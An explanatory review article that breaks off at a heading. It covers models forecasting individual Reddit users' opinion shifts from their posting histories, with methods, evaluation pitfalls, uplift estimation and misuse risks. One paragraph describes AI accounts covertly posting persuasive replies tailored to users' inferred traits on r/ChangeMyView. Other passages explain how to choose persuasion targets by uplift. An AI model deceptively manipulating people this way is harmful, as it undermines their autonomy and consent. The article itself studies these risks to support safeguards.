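# Models that predict individual users' opinion shifts from their posting histories: misuse risks and safeguards

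## What these models predict and why the predictions could be misused

Researchers in computational social science train models on people's online posts to predict whether a particular person's position on an issue will change. The input is one account's posting history, usually from a public forum such as Reddit, and the output is a category or a probability for that account. Suppose a Reddit user has posted a few dozen comments a year about Brexit since the 2016 referendum, most of them neutral and some in favour of leaving the European Union. A model takes everything the account posted up to March 2019 and returns a 15% chance that its comments will lean towards remaining by that autumn. A political scientist could combine this figure with those for thousands of other accounts to study how positions in a debate become fixed, but a campaign could also use it to decide whom to contact.

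The user and the 15% are invented, but the material is real. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) analysed 871,955 posts and comments written on the forum r/Brexit between November 2015 and February 2021. They divided those years into 27 periods at political turning points and tried to predict where individual users would stand in the next period.

### Stance and opinion shift

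A stance is a person's position for, against or neutral on a stated issue, as inferred from what they write. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) defines the task as a function, Stance(T, U | G), that takes a target G and either a text T or a user U, and returns favour, against or none. Stance differs from sentiment, the emotional tone of a text, because it is defined relative to a target. For example, a tweet lamenting Hillary Clinton's election defeat is negative in tone but favourable to Clinton. In a set of 4,063 tweets labelled for both stance and sentiment, only about 35% of those in favour of their target had a positive tone.

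Most research has assigned stances to single messages, as *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) observes. A prediction about a person needs a rule for combining that person's messages. Rizoiu and colleagues count a user's pro-Brexit (P), anti-Brexit (A) and neutral (N) comments within a period, and their formula simplifies to

polarity = P / (P + N) − A / (A + N)

which runs from −1 (strongly anti-Brexit) to +1 (strongly pro-Brexit). If the user in the example wrote two pro-Brexit and three neutral comments in a period, the score is 2/5 − 0 = 0.4. A majority vote over the same five comments would make the user neutral, as it does 83% of r/Brexit users.

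An opinion shift is a change in a person's stance between two points in time, but researchers observe only changes in what the person posts. An r/Brexit user may change their mind without telling anyone, or may stop posting. About 70% of r/Brexit users appear in only one of the 27 periods.

The number of shifts also depends on where the researcher divides the opinion scale. In *Modeling the Impact of Group Interactions on Climate-related Opinion Change in Reddit*, Antelmi, Spagnuolo and Aiello (2025) used a language model to score comments from 0 to 1 by how strongly they supported the statement that climate change is a real concern. They then divided the scale into classes and counted a shift whenever a user's successive scores fell into different classes. With a single cut at 0.6, a move from 0.55 to 0.65 counts as a shift, but a larger move from 0.65 to 0.95 does not. They averaged their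 main results over 84 placements of the cuts.

### From a present stance to the effect of a message

A posting history consists of one account's dated posts and comments from before the prediction. Its simplest use is to infer the user's position on Brexit in March 2019. Even this can go beyond what the user chose to say. Aldayel and Magdy distinguish detecting views people express from predicting views they never stated. Predicting an unstated view might mean guessing the user's position on Scottish independence from comments about Brexit.

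A stance forecast predicts a user's later stance from their posting history, without reference to any particular message. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, set this task for 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Given a user's earlier comments and a new discussion, a model predicts which of four to ten listed stances the user will take. The forecast assumes that the user will join the discussion. A model that forecasts stance well may not forecast change well. On r/Brexit, Antelmi and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a user's later polarity was their current polarity, and that stability was easier to predict than change.

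A view-change prediction estimates whether a particular comment will change a particular user's stated view. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this prediction from a user's post, one reply to it and everything the user wrote on Reddit before, which averages 784 items and can reach 19,000. The system searches the history for traits that bear on the argument but do not appear in the post. For a post on healthcare policy, it might look for signs that the user values individual autonomy above collective benefit. A language model condenses the results into a short profile, and another model uses the post, the reply and the profile to predict whether the reply will change the user's view.

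Persuadability is how much a message would change a person's stance compared with what would have happened without it. Its numerical measure is the uplift:

uplift = P(shift with the message) − P(shift without it)

Suppose the Brexit user has a 15% chance of shifting if left alone and a 16% chance after reading a certain article, while a second user's chances are 2% and 9%. A stance forecast ranks the first user higher, but the article has a much larger effect on the second, with an uplift of 7 percentage points compared with 1. A view-change prediction would also rank the first user higher, because it gives only the chance of a shift with the message, 16% and 9%. To estimate the uplift, researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not receive the message, ideally after assigning them at random.

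Some studies change only simulated stances, not those of real people. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) examines how the stances of language models imitating participants in Reddit discussions shift when the researchers rewrite the surrounding conversation. Its ethics statement treats those shifts as facts about the models, not as evidence that any human changed their mind.

### r/ChangeMyView and its deltas

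On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post opinions they hold, and others argue against them in the comments. When a comment changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster replies with the symbol Δ, known as a delta. Each delta is a dated report that a particular comment changed a particular person's view, which most online arguments lack. The poster's username also leads to whatever else they have written on Reddit. In *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022) gathered seven years of the forum, comprising 39,845 posts by 26,074 users and 2.4 million comments. They call it an ideal place to study opinion change because of these labels.

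A delta is a coarse label because it can stand for any of the three outcomes that *Change My View?* (2026) separates: full reversals; modifications, in which the poster qualifies the original position; and concessions, in which the poster grants a good point without really changing their mind. Still, a delta seems to be more than a courtesy. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared the political forums that users took part in before and after posting, and found that those who reported a change of view were more likely to leave or join certain communities. They were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

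Deltas are poorer evidence of persuadability. A poster who arrived half convinced might have given a delta to any competent reply, and nobody can observe what that poster would have thought without reading any replies. The posters also volunteered to have strangers argue with them. They take part in 107 Reddit communities on average, compared with 46 for users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. A model trained on their deltas may not work for the Brexit user, who never asked anyone to change their mind.

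### What the research is for

Much of this work began as an attempt to understand polarisation. In *Investigating User Radicalization*, Sakketou, Lahnala and colleagues built a dataset of users' stances over time because researchers who worried about the polarising effects of social media had too little data on how individuals' opinions change. Rizoiu and colleagues asked whether exposure to opposing views changes users' stances. On r/Brexit it mostly did not, and they advise platforms to show opposing views to newcomers, whose positions have not yet settled. Australian defence research bodies helped fund that study. *Who Is at Risk?* estimates Reddit users' risk of radicalisation to help individuals, platforms and policymakers limit the harm.

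Another aim is to inform the public. Antelmi and colleagues present models of opinion change as a guide for climate action initiatives. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which describes a system for generating arguments, gives the example of health advice that fails because it ignores a patient's particular fears or culture; messages that fit the patient better could raise vaccine uptake. Zhao and colleagues list opinion polling, market research and policymaking among the uses of stance forecasts. Park and colleagues name health coaching, tutoring and targeted marketing. Because the intended uses already include commercial persuasion, a reviewer cannot separate acceptable projects from misuse by asking whether anyone intends to persuade.

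Researchers also need to measure how persuasive AI systems have become. Park and colleagues mention safety assessment of language models as an application of their method. Experiments can measure persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with participants between four and a half and ten months after their conversations. Some answered the same attitude questions again, while others received £1 and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Such experiments produce records of which conversations persuaded which people, and the researchers withheld most transcripts partly because those records could be used to train persuasion models.

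### The dual-use worry

Work is dual-use when the same result can serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. A score for how likely a person is to change their mind fits the description closely, since it can place that person in a study or on a contact list without any alteration to the model. Researchers have begun to acknowledge this in their ethics statements:

- *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) states that a persuasion prediction model "presents a dual-use dilemma", because others could use its findings to manipulate public opinion or "exploit vulnerable audiences".
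- *Forecasting Political News Engagement on Social Media* (2026) describes forecasting a user's future engagement with news as a type of profiling, which someone could use "to target users susceptible to misinformation sharing".
- *STATe-of-Thoughts* warns that micro-targeting, the tailoring of messages to narrow audiences, could persuade people "to vote against their interests". It adds that persuasion is not inherently manipulative.

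Other statements are less thorough. The one in *Brexit Means Brexit* covers how the researchers obtained the data and does not mention misuse. Park and colleagues raise user autonomy, and answer that their system only predicts a change of view and neither writes persuasive messages nor intervenes with anyone. That is a real but modest limit, because a persuader can easily generate a hundred versions of an argument with a language model and then use predictions to choose among them. The stated task of *PRIME* (2025), which also uses r/ChangeMyView histories, is to recommend the most persuasive reply for a given poster.

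Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a similar experiment on r/ChangeMyView users without their knowledge. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the team used 34 AI accounts, which posted more than 1,500 comments. Language models inferred posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting histories so that replies could draw on them. For each post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, another model ranked them, and an account posted the top-ranked one. Reddit banned the accounts after the moderators made the experiment public. The experiment shows that a small team can build such a system. We cannot tell from it how much the posting histories helped, because the released comments do not indicate which of them used personal information.

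Wrong predictions can also harm people. Zhao and colleagues caution against treating their model's outputs as verified beliefs or using them for consequential decisions about individuals. If a platform or employer took the invented 15% as a fact about the Brexit user's loyalties, the user could suffer for an opinion they never held.

### What a reviewer has to decide

Anyone who runs, approves or regulates such a project faces seven questions. Their order matters because a forecast that is barely better than guessing needs different safeguards from one that would change a campaign's results.

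1. How well does the model forecast opinion shifts, as opposed to stances that stay the same?
2. How much would its forecasts add to what a persuader could already do without them?
3. Who could misuse them, and which people would be harmed?
4. May the researchers use these people's posts at all, given consent, platform terms and data protection law?
5. If they replace usernames with codes or remove them, can someone still work out who wrote the posts?
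6. Which of the data, code, trained models and individual scores should they release, to whom and on what terms?
7. Which rules on profiling, manipulation and political targeting bind the people who use the model afterwards?

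## Checking how well a model forecasts opinion change from past posts

Models currently forecast opinion shifts poorly. In discussions of climate change, the most sensitive of three models correctly placed 8% of the people who shifted. Large language models given a person's earlier comments correctly predict their stance in a new discussion roughly a quarter of the time. Published scores can look better because researchers often average results for people who shifted with results for people who didn't, exclude people who stopped posting, and treat a classifier's label for each post as correct.

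### From posts to a forecast

A typical stance forecast takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect posting histories and divide them into periods.
2. They label the stance of every post.
3. They combine each user's labels into one score per period.
4. They train a model to predict the user's score in the next period from the user's activity in the current one.

Rizoiu and colleagues worked through these steps for r/Brexit, using data from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit content. The archive holds only what people wrote, so it has no record of someone who read the forum every day without commenting.

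There were nearly 872,000 submissions, too many to label by hand, so the team labelled a sample and trained a classifier to label the rest. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to mark each text as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight workers judged each text, and the team used the label that at least five of them chose, discarding texts without such a majority. A few prolific workers were clicking without reading. The team identified them because they rarely agreed with the others, and had other workers redo their work. This left 5,024 labelled texts, of which 225 were pro-Brexit, 887 anti-Brexit and 3,912 neither.

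The classifier, a version of the language model BERT that the team had adapted to the forum's vocabulary, gave the right label to 78.3% of these texts. That sounds better than it is, since a program that answered "neither" every time would be right for 77.9%. For this reason researchers usually report the F1 score as well. For any one stance, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the texts that the classifier correctly gave that stance, FP those it wrongly gave it, and FN those it missed. Macro F1 is the plain average over the stances, so the rare pro-Brexit texts weigh as much as the common neutral ones. The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.555, against 0.26 for random guessing. Its performance on the whole forum is probably lower, because the test left out the texts that people found ambiguous.

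Part of the difficulty is that Reddit users often quote their opponents to mock them, so a word like "remoaner", an insult for people who wanted to stay in the European Union, also appears in anti-Brexit comments. When Rizoiu and colleagues added training texts they had labelled by such keywords, macro F1 fell to 0.46.

The third step uses the polarity formula, P/(P + N) − A/(A + N). P, N and A are the numbers of pro-Brexit, neutral and anti-Brexit comments a user writes, and 0/0 counts as 0. Suppose the invented Brexit user writes three pro-Brexit, one anti-Brexit and six neutral comments in one period. The score is 3/9 − 1/7 = 0.19. In the next period the user writes one pro-Brexit, two anti-Brexit and four neutral comments, so the score is 1/5 − 2/6 = −0.13. By this measure, the user has moved from a mild pro-Brexit lean to a mild anti-Brexit one.

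A user who writes little can get an extreme score. A single pro-Brexit comment gives 1, the highest possible value, while one pro-Brexit comment among 99 neutral ones gives 0.01. The score also fails for people who never write a neutral comment. Nine pro-Brexit comments and one anti-Brexit comment give 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, the same score as for someone with no view. A reviewer should therefore check how many comments each score is based on before interpreting a change in it.

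### How label errors turn into apparent shifts

An error rate that is tolerable for labeling single posts causes much larger problems when detecting change, because the researcher needs two correct labels for each person. Suppose a classifier labels 78% of posts correctly, each user writes one post per period, and errors in the two periods are independent. For a user whose stance didn't change, the chance that both labels are correct is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%. A few users will get the same wrong label twice and still look stable, but between 34% and 39% of users whose stance didn't change will appear to have shifted.

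These false shifts can easily outnumber the real ones. If 100 of 1,000 such users really change their stance, and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other two stances, the data will contain about 412 apparent shifts. Only about 82 of those will come from users who really changed, so a model trained on this data learns mostly to forecast the classifier's mistakes.

Having more posts per person helps a lot. With five posts in each period, at least three of the five labels are right 93% of the time, so a majority vote gets both periods right for about 86% of users whose opinions didn't change. Real errors are less regular than this example assumes. A sarcastic writer whom the classifier misreads in both periods will look stable, and on r/Brexit the classifier does much worse on comments that take a side than on neutral ones. Still, a reviewer can use the calculation to quickly judge whether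 a reported number of shifts is plausible.

Poor labels can also make a forecast look good. Largeron, Mardale and Rizoiu (2021), in *Linking the Dynamics of User Stance to the Structure of Online Discussions*, studied r/Brexit up to April 2019. They had no labelled Reddit texts, so they used a classifier trained on tweets, with hashtags such as #voteleave and #strongerin marking the two camps. The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.887 on Twitter, and their best forecasts of users' next stance on Reddit reached 0.539. When the crowd workers' labels became available five years later, the classifier's labels matched them on only about 25% of comments, mainly because it labelled too many comments neutral.

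With the better labels, forecasts of the next stance scored 0.368. The two studies cover different periods, so the gap does not come from the labels alone, but Rizoiu and colleagues conclude that the corrected labels make forecasting harder. The earlier labels were probably easier to forecast because a classifier that relies on a person's vocabulary will misread that person the same way each time. The forecasting model also received the current label as an input, so it could score well by predicting the same mistake again.

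### Stability and change on r/Brexit

The forecasting models for r/Brexit used four kinds of information about a user: the words they wrote, how much they posted, how people of each stance replied to them, and the mix of stances in the discussions they joined. In the 2021 study, the mix of stances predicted a user's next stance better than any of the others, including the user's own words. Largeron and colleagues took this as a sign that discussions influence their participants, but it is equally consistent with people choosing discussions that suit their existing views.

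They also broke down their best model's results by whether users changed their stance, which few studies do. F1 was between 0.59 and 0.68 for users who kept their stance and between 0.34 and 0.51 for those who changed. Among the changers, the model did best on neutral users who turned against Brexit (0.51) or in favour of it (0.45), which the researchers highlighted because undecided voters often settle elections. It would be rash to rely on that result, because the labels seldom matched human judgement. Some of those users may have been partisans all along whom the classifier had first labelled neutral.

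In the 2026 study, a user's current polarity was the best predictor of their next polarity, followed by the share of anti-Brexit comments in the discussions they joined. The team then tried three more elaborate models. The first added counts of the triangles of users who reply to each other, sorted by their stances. The second was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each of a user's contacts. The third was a neural network that processed a user's comments in order. Adding the triangle counts raised F1 from 0.368 to 0.371, and the other two models gave no improvement. Largeron and colleagues had given 0.33 as the score for random guessing among three stances.

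Rizoiu and colleagues attribute this ceiling to self-selection, arguing that the finer pattern of a user's contacts does not improve predictions once a model accounts for which discussions the user chooses. Noisy labels would also produce a ceiling, since no model can predict random errors in the scores it is meant to match. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, which would require running the same models on hand-labelled histories.

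### The people who stop posting

Researchers can check a forecast of someone's next stance only if that person posts again. On r/Brexit, 70.5% of users appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% posted in three or more consecutive periods. Because researchers can train and test forecasts only on users who return, their conclusions are subject to survivorship bias and may not hold for other users.

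The users who came back differed from the others mainly in how active they were. They had written 18.5 comments per period on average, against 3.8 for those who left. A rise of one standard deviation in activity doubled the odds of returning. About half of the users who had exchanged comments with one of the forum's most prolific members returned, compared with a third of the others. Strength of opinion made no significant difference once the researchers took activity into account. The leavers had initially seemed more extreme because the polarity formula gives a person with one partisan comment the highest possible score.

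On r/Brexit, then, the bias favours active users more than either camp. On another forum it could favour one side, and opinion would appear to shift even though no user had changed their mind. Suppose 60 users support a policy and 40 oppose it, and half the supporters stop posting. Support among the remaining users falls from 60% to 43%. Rizoiu and colleagues suggest using their method to flag cases in which an apparent change of opinion is really a change in who is posting.

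They also recommend that researchers predict presence and stance together. In the simplest version, the chance of seeing a shift is

P(observed shift) = P(posts again) × P(shift, given that the user posts again)

If the hypothetical Brexit user has a one-in-three chance of posting again, and a 15% chance of shifting opinion if they do, there is a 5% chance that anyone will observe a shift. This data can't show what the user will think if they stop posting. They may also start again after a gap, as 28% of users did after the team had counted them as gone for missing one period.

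### Beating the guess that nobody changes

The simplest forecast is that everyone will keep their present stance. It needs no model and is surprisingly hard to beat. Antelmi and colleagues' study of climate discussions provides the numbers for a comparison. It covers 363,350 comments by 54,923 users in six Reddit communities between July 2020 and December 2022.

Their method simulates how opinions spread. Each user starts with a score between 0 and 1 for their concern about climate change. At every step, the user moves towards groups whose average score is within 0.15 of their own, ignores groups somewhat further off, and moves away from groups that differ by 0.30 or more. Members who are close to the rest of their group have more influence. The researchers ran the simulation on three maps of who influences whom. The first treated everyone in the same part of a thread as a group, the second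 split those groups into pairs, and the third linked only people who had replied to each other.

In the combined data, about 54% of users ended in a different opinion class from the one they started in. The group-based model correctly placed 8% of them, the model with pairs 7% and the reply-based model 5%. For users who had not changed, the figures were 83%, 86% and 90%, respectively. Overall, the three models were right for 43% to 44% of users, while predicting that nobody changes would have been right for 46%.

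The comparison also shows that a single score can be misleading. The reply-based model had the best overall score because it predicted the fewest changes, but it was the worst at finding people who changed. The group-based model found more of them, as its designers had hoped, but it also wrongly predicted changes for more people who stayed in the same class. Roughly one in five of the users it predicted would move to a new class ended up in that class.

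The 54% is also somewhat doubtful, because some of the users the models missed had probably not changed their opinions. The comments were scored by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, which recognised 90% of clearly positive or negative comments when checked against human labels. At that rate, both labels would be right for 81% of users whose opinions had not changed. Small differences in score that move a user into another class would lower that figure further.

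### Large language models and the right person's history

Large language models can read a posting history without anyone first turning it into scores. Zhao and colleagues tested how well the models use these histories. Their benchmark, Stance-Bench, published in September 2026, has 2,499 prediction tasks about Hacker News users. For each task, a model saw up to eight of the user's earlier discussions, the new discussion with everything the user wrote removed, and an average of about six possible stances.

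On the 781 test tasks, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the right stance 27.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 26.9%. Random guessing among six stances would be right about 17% of the time. The larger models had no clear advantage over the small one, which suggests that general ability does not help much with this task. The test does not cover changes of stance, which could be harder to predict.

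The team tried methods that have improved language models at mathematics and programming, and found four ways in which they fail here:

- *Incorrect consensus.* Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer works when errors scatter. Here the answers agreed with each other and were wrong. Four attempts by Gemini 3.7 Flash produced only 1.29 different stances on average, and in two-thirds of the tasks none of the four was right.
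- *Selection failure.* When the researchers asked the same model for four deliberately varied answers, the right stance was among them 73% of the time. The model then picked it in only 35% of those cases, little better than choosing one of the four at random.
- *Response overfitting.* Training Qwen3-8B on users' real comments made it better at reproducing such comments. Its accuracy on stances fell from 27.8% to 19.5%.
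- *Early plateau.* Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised accuracy on a validation set from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first half of training and to only 25.4% in the second. The method learns by comparing eight answers to the same task. In more than half of the cases all eight earned the same reward, usually because all were wrong or all were right, and the comparison taught the model nothing.

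The most informative experiment tested whether the models used information about the individual user. Its predictor combined Qwen3-8B's direct score for each stance with a separate reading of the user's most relevant old comments, and it was right 28.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 25.7% when the separate reading used a different user's comments, and it was 25.5% with the direct scores alone. The user's own comments therefore added about 2.5 percentage points, while another user's added almost nothing.

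The gap in macro F1 between the right history and a stranger's was small, at 1.9 points, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.2 to 3.9) includes zero, so the data do not settle whether the effect is real. The swap was also incomplete because the direct scores still used the right user's history, so the experiment may understate how much a history helps. Even so, most of the accuracy in these forecasts could come from knowing which stances are common in a discussion, and a campaign would learn nothing about any individual from that.

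### Predicting which reply changes a view

View-change prediction starts from better labels, because posters on r/ChangeMyView award the deltas themselves.

The system of Park and colleagues retrieves items from the poster's history, condenses them into a profile and predicts whether the reply will change the poster's mind. A language model writes the search query about something the post leaves out, instead of using the post itself as the query. The profile is a few bullet points, for example that the poster values practicality and weighs costs against enjoyment. The predicting model then answers in the role of the person profiled, saying yes or no to whether the reply would change that person's mind.

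Nobody has labelled which old comments reveal how a person responds to arguments, so the researchers used the predictor's performance as the training signal. They generated 16 profiles from each set of comments, measured how well the predictor did with each, and trained the profiling model to write more like the four that worked best and less like the four that worked worst. They then scored every old comment by how well the profiles that included it had worked, and trained the query writer to find high-scoring comments.

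The two reported measures are F1 and AUC (area under the curve). F1 here measures only how well the model identifies replies that won a delta. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen reply that won a delta above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
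|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5 | 0.372 | 0.379 | not reported | not reported |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the profile raised F1 by two-fifths, but the AUC only rose from 0.654 to 0.683. The two measures can differ because F1 depends on the model's threshold for predicting yes. A model that rarely predicts yes may gain a lot of F1 by doing so more often, even if it hardly improves at telling good replies from bad ones. The AUC doesn't depend on that threshold, so it is a better measure of what the history contributed. By that measure, the history helped the two Llama models but not GPT-4o mini. With GPT-5, the gain in F1 almost vanished, but the researchers had tuned the other parts of the system to GPT-4o mini and expect a larger gain from retraining them.

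The content of the profile mattered more than the amount of history. When the team gave Llama-3.3-70B a user's 500 latest posts and comments without a profile, F1 was 0.261, lower than with no history. Profiles that listed only demographic traits also did worse than the trained ones. These results count in favour of the method. But the three main predictors' scores for how useful each old comment was had rank correlations close to zero. The scores would probably correlate more strongly if the comments revealed something stable about a person's openness to argument, so part of what the system learns may be how to steer a particular predictor.

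Every post in the dataset received at least one reply that changed the poster's mind. The system therefore learned which replies persuaded people who did change their minds, but it never had to distinguish these people from those whom no reply persuaded. The researchers also state that no poster appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. However, their counts for the three sets (1,257, 69 and 69) add up to 1,395, while the dataset has only 1,326 posters. The excess is exactly 69, which suggests that the validation and test sets contain the same people. The training set seems to be separate, so the effect on the scores may be small, but a reviewer should ask about the overlap.

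Without a user's posting history, language models are weak judges of what persuades people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had won a delta and one that had not. The models judged every reply separately, in the role of the original poster, and got between 41% and 46% of their judgements wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.178 for agreement with the posters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

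The models also made similar mistakes, agreeing with each other far more than with the posters, so a vote among several of them would not help much. Posters tended to reward replies that added new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Both favoured longer replies, so anyone testing a predictor should compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the longer reply.

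In an early test on r/ChangeMyView, human judges did no better than chance at predicting who would change their mind. They saw two posts, one by an author who later did and one by an author who did not, and picked the right one half the time.

### Checks for a reviewer

A single accuracy figure is not enough to show that a model can forecast change. Researchers should compare the model's accuracy with that of a baseline that assumes the same users all keep their last recorded stance. They should also report results separately for users who changed their stance and users who did not. When the task is to predict whether a user's view will change, the equivalent baseline is the same model without the posting history. Any improvement over that baseline comes from the personal data. This comparison matters for privacy as well as accuracy, because a project that gains nothing from posting histories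 has little reason to collect them.

A fair test also trains the model on earlier periods and has it predict later ones. The input should exclude anything the person wrote after the shift. Not every task called "forecasting" meets this standard. *StanceFlip* (Chai, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines a "forecasting" task in which a model receives a whole conversation and must find the turn where a speaker changes sides. This is useful for labelling data, but it doesn't involve predicting the future.

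To see where users drop out of the data, reviewers can ask for the number remaining at each stage, from the raw data to the final test. If a project starts with 50,000 accounts and tests on 2,000, its claims apply to people like those 2,000. Treating "did not post again" as a possible outcome keeps users who left in the analysis. The results should also hold if the definition of leaving changes, say from one missed period to three.

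To check the labels, it is better to draw a sample of apparent shifts and have people read the posts before and after each one without knowing what the classifier decided. A random sample of posts is not enough, because most posts come from people whose opinions did not change. If the readers confirm only one shift in five, as in the example of the 1,000 users, the forecasts have little to do with opinion change.

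To test whether the model relies on personal information, the researchers should replace a user's entire history with that of another user in the same discussion and keep everything else the same. Repeating this with several replacement users gives a range of results, so the finding doesn't depend on one chance choice. If accuracy hardly falls, the model has learned about the topic rather than the individual user. This lowers the risk that someone could use it to single people out, but measuring uplift requires a different kind of experiment.

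Finally, anyone who intends to use the predicted probabilities has to check calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 15% of the users it gives a 15% chance of shifting do shift. A model can rank people correctly and still be poorly calibrated, and language models can be far off. In the balanced test by Chen and colleagues, where half the replies had succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted that about 80% would succeed and GLM-4.7 predicted about 33%. The predictions also depended on the wording of the question, as all eight models predicted fewer changes of mind when asked to judge as outside observers instead of as the poster.

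Evaluators can check calibration by grouping users by their forecast and comparing each group's average forecast with the share who shifted. This takes a fair number of people, because in a group of 100 users with a true rate of 15%, chance alone can put the observed share anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Calibration holds only for the population in which it was measured. Every poster in Park and colleagues' data had changed their mind at least once, and Chai and colleagues built their partly synthetic conversations so that changes of side would be common, at about 20%. Probabilities tuned on either dataset would be too high for an ordinary forum where people seldom change their minds.

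## Estimating how much the forecasts would help someone trying to persuade

Forecasts from posting histories would probably add little to a persuasion campaign now, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. People who are about to change their minds are not always easy to persuade, and a campaign wastes its message on anyone who would have shifted anyway. In most experiments, messages tailored to personal data have been only slightly more persuasive than a good generic message. Small gains could still matter in a close vote, or if AI makes persuasion much cheaper and more effective.

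### Who shifts and who can be persuaded

Uplift is the difference that a message makes to a person's chance of shifting. Marketers estimate the same kind of difference to avoid spending money on customers who would have bought the product anyway. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) divides people into four groups by how they respond to an intervention. For a campaign that wants people to move to its side, the groups are:

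- *Persuadables*, who shift only if they receive the message.
- *Sure things*, who shift either way.
- *Lost causes*, who keep their stance either way.
- *Do-not-disturbs*, who would have shifted if the campaign had left them alone.

The average uplift in a population is the share of persuadables minus the share of do-not-disturbs. If everyone belonged firmly to one group, even a perfect forecast of who will shift without the message would mislead the campaign, because it would pick out the sure things and the do-not-disturbs and class every persuadable as having stable opinions.

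Real people are less clear-cut, so it is more useful to compare chances. Suppose a campaign can choose between two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shifting without the message | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of shifting with the message | 21% | 9% |
| Uplift | 1 point | 4 points |
| Extra shifts per 1,000 messages | 10 | 40 |

A campaign that ranks people by forecast will contact group A and gain 10 shifts per 1,000 messages, whereas contacting group B would gain 40. If the groups are the same size, choosing recipients at random would gain 25. The campaign might never notice its mistake, because 210 of every 1,000 people it contacts in group A will shift, compared with 90 if it contacted group B.

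*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) gives a real example of this. It analyses an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York City, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper estimates how much of this benefit the colleges would have kept by reminding only half the students. Reminding a random half would have kept 50% of it. Reminding the half least likely to apply on their own, who might seem to need a reminder most, would have kept less than a third. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have kept 68%.

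However, the opposite rule also worked well in this case. Reminding the students who were most likely to apply anyway did much better than choosing at random, because the reminders worked best on people who were already close to applying. A simple model captures this by assuming that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds of applying:

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + β

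Here p₀ is the chance of applying without a reminder and p₁ the chance with one. If β is 0.3, a reminder raises a 50% chance to 57%, but a 5% chance only to 6.6%. Choosing students with this model would have kept about 75% of the benefit, more than the complicated method that estimated each student's effect directly would have kept.

If opinion shifts follow the same pattern, forecasts are more useful to a persuader than the example of groups A and B suggests. Most people's chance of shifting is well below 50%, and in that range the model predicts the largest effects for those with the highest chance. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that forecasts of outcomes can guide decisions better than estimates of effects when effects are small and correlated with outcomes. Small effects are hard to estimate, and errors in the estimates can lead to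 worse decisions than relying on forecasts would. But forecasts have performed poorly in campaigns to retain customers, where contact can drive some people away. Researchers do not yet know which of these cases political opinions resemble.

### Why measuring uplift takes an experiment

A posting history alone cannot show uplift, because it does not record what a person who read a message would have done without it. Comparing people who read the message with people who did not works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and on a forum they usually are not. Suppose experienced debaters reply to everyone who already sounds doubtful and to no one else, and their replies have no effect. If 30% of the doubtful people shift their opinions and 10% of the others do, the replies will appear to raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

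Random assignment solves this problem because only chance decides who receives the message. The average effect for people with characteristics x is then

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

where E is the average, Y is 1 for a person who shifts and 0 for one who does not, and T is 1 for a person who received the message and 0 for one who did not. X can include anything the researcher recorded beforehand, such as features of a posting history. Histories can therefore help to predict uplift, but only once an experiment has shown how people with different histories respond.

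Such an experiment has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 4-point uplift in group B and the 1-point uplift in group A at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 4,000 people who see the message and 4,000 who don't in each group, or 16,000 in total. Finding out which of hundreds of features predict a response is even harder. Athey and colleagues had 25,167 students in the 2017 data and still describe their estimates of individual differences as noisy. A platform or a large advertiser can run experiments on this scale much more easily than someone who has only an archive of Reddit posts.

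Language models might reduce the need for new experiments by predicting who will respond to a message. Brannon's doctoral thesis, *Language Models as Opinion Models* (2025), tested this on 28 randomised experiments. The models predicted differences between people's responses better than strong baselines did. Training them on news coverage from the time of the experiments raised performance to more than three times the baseline. The improvement faltered on experiments and demographic groups absent from the training data, which is a serious weakness for anyone planning a new campaign.

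### How an inaccurate forecast could still be useful

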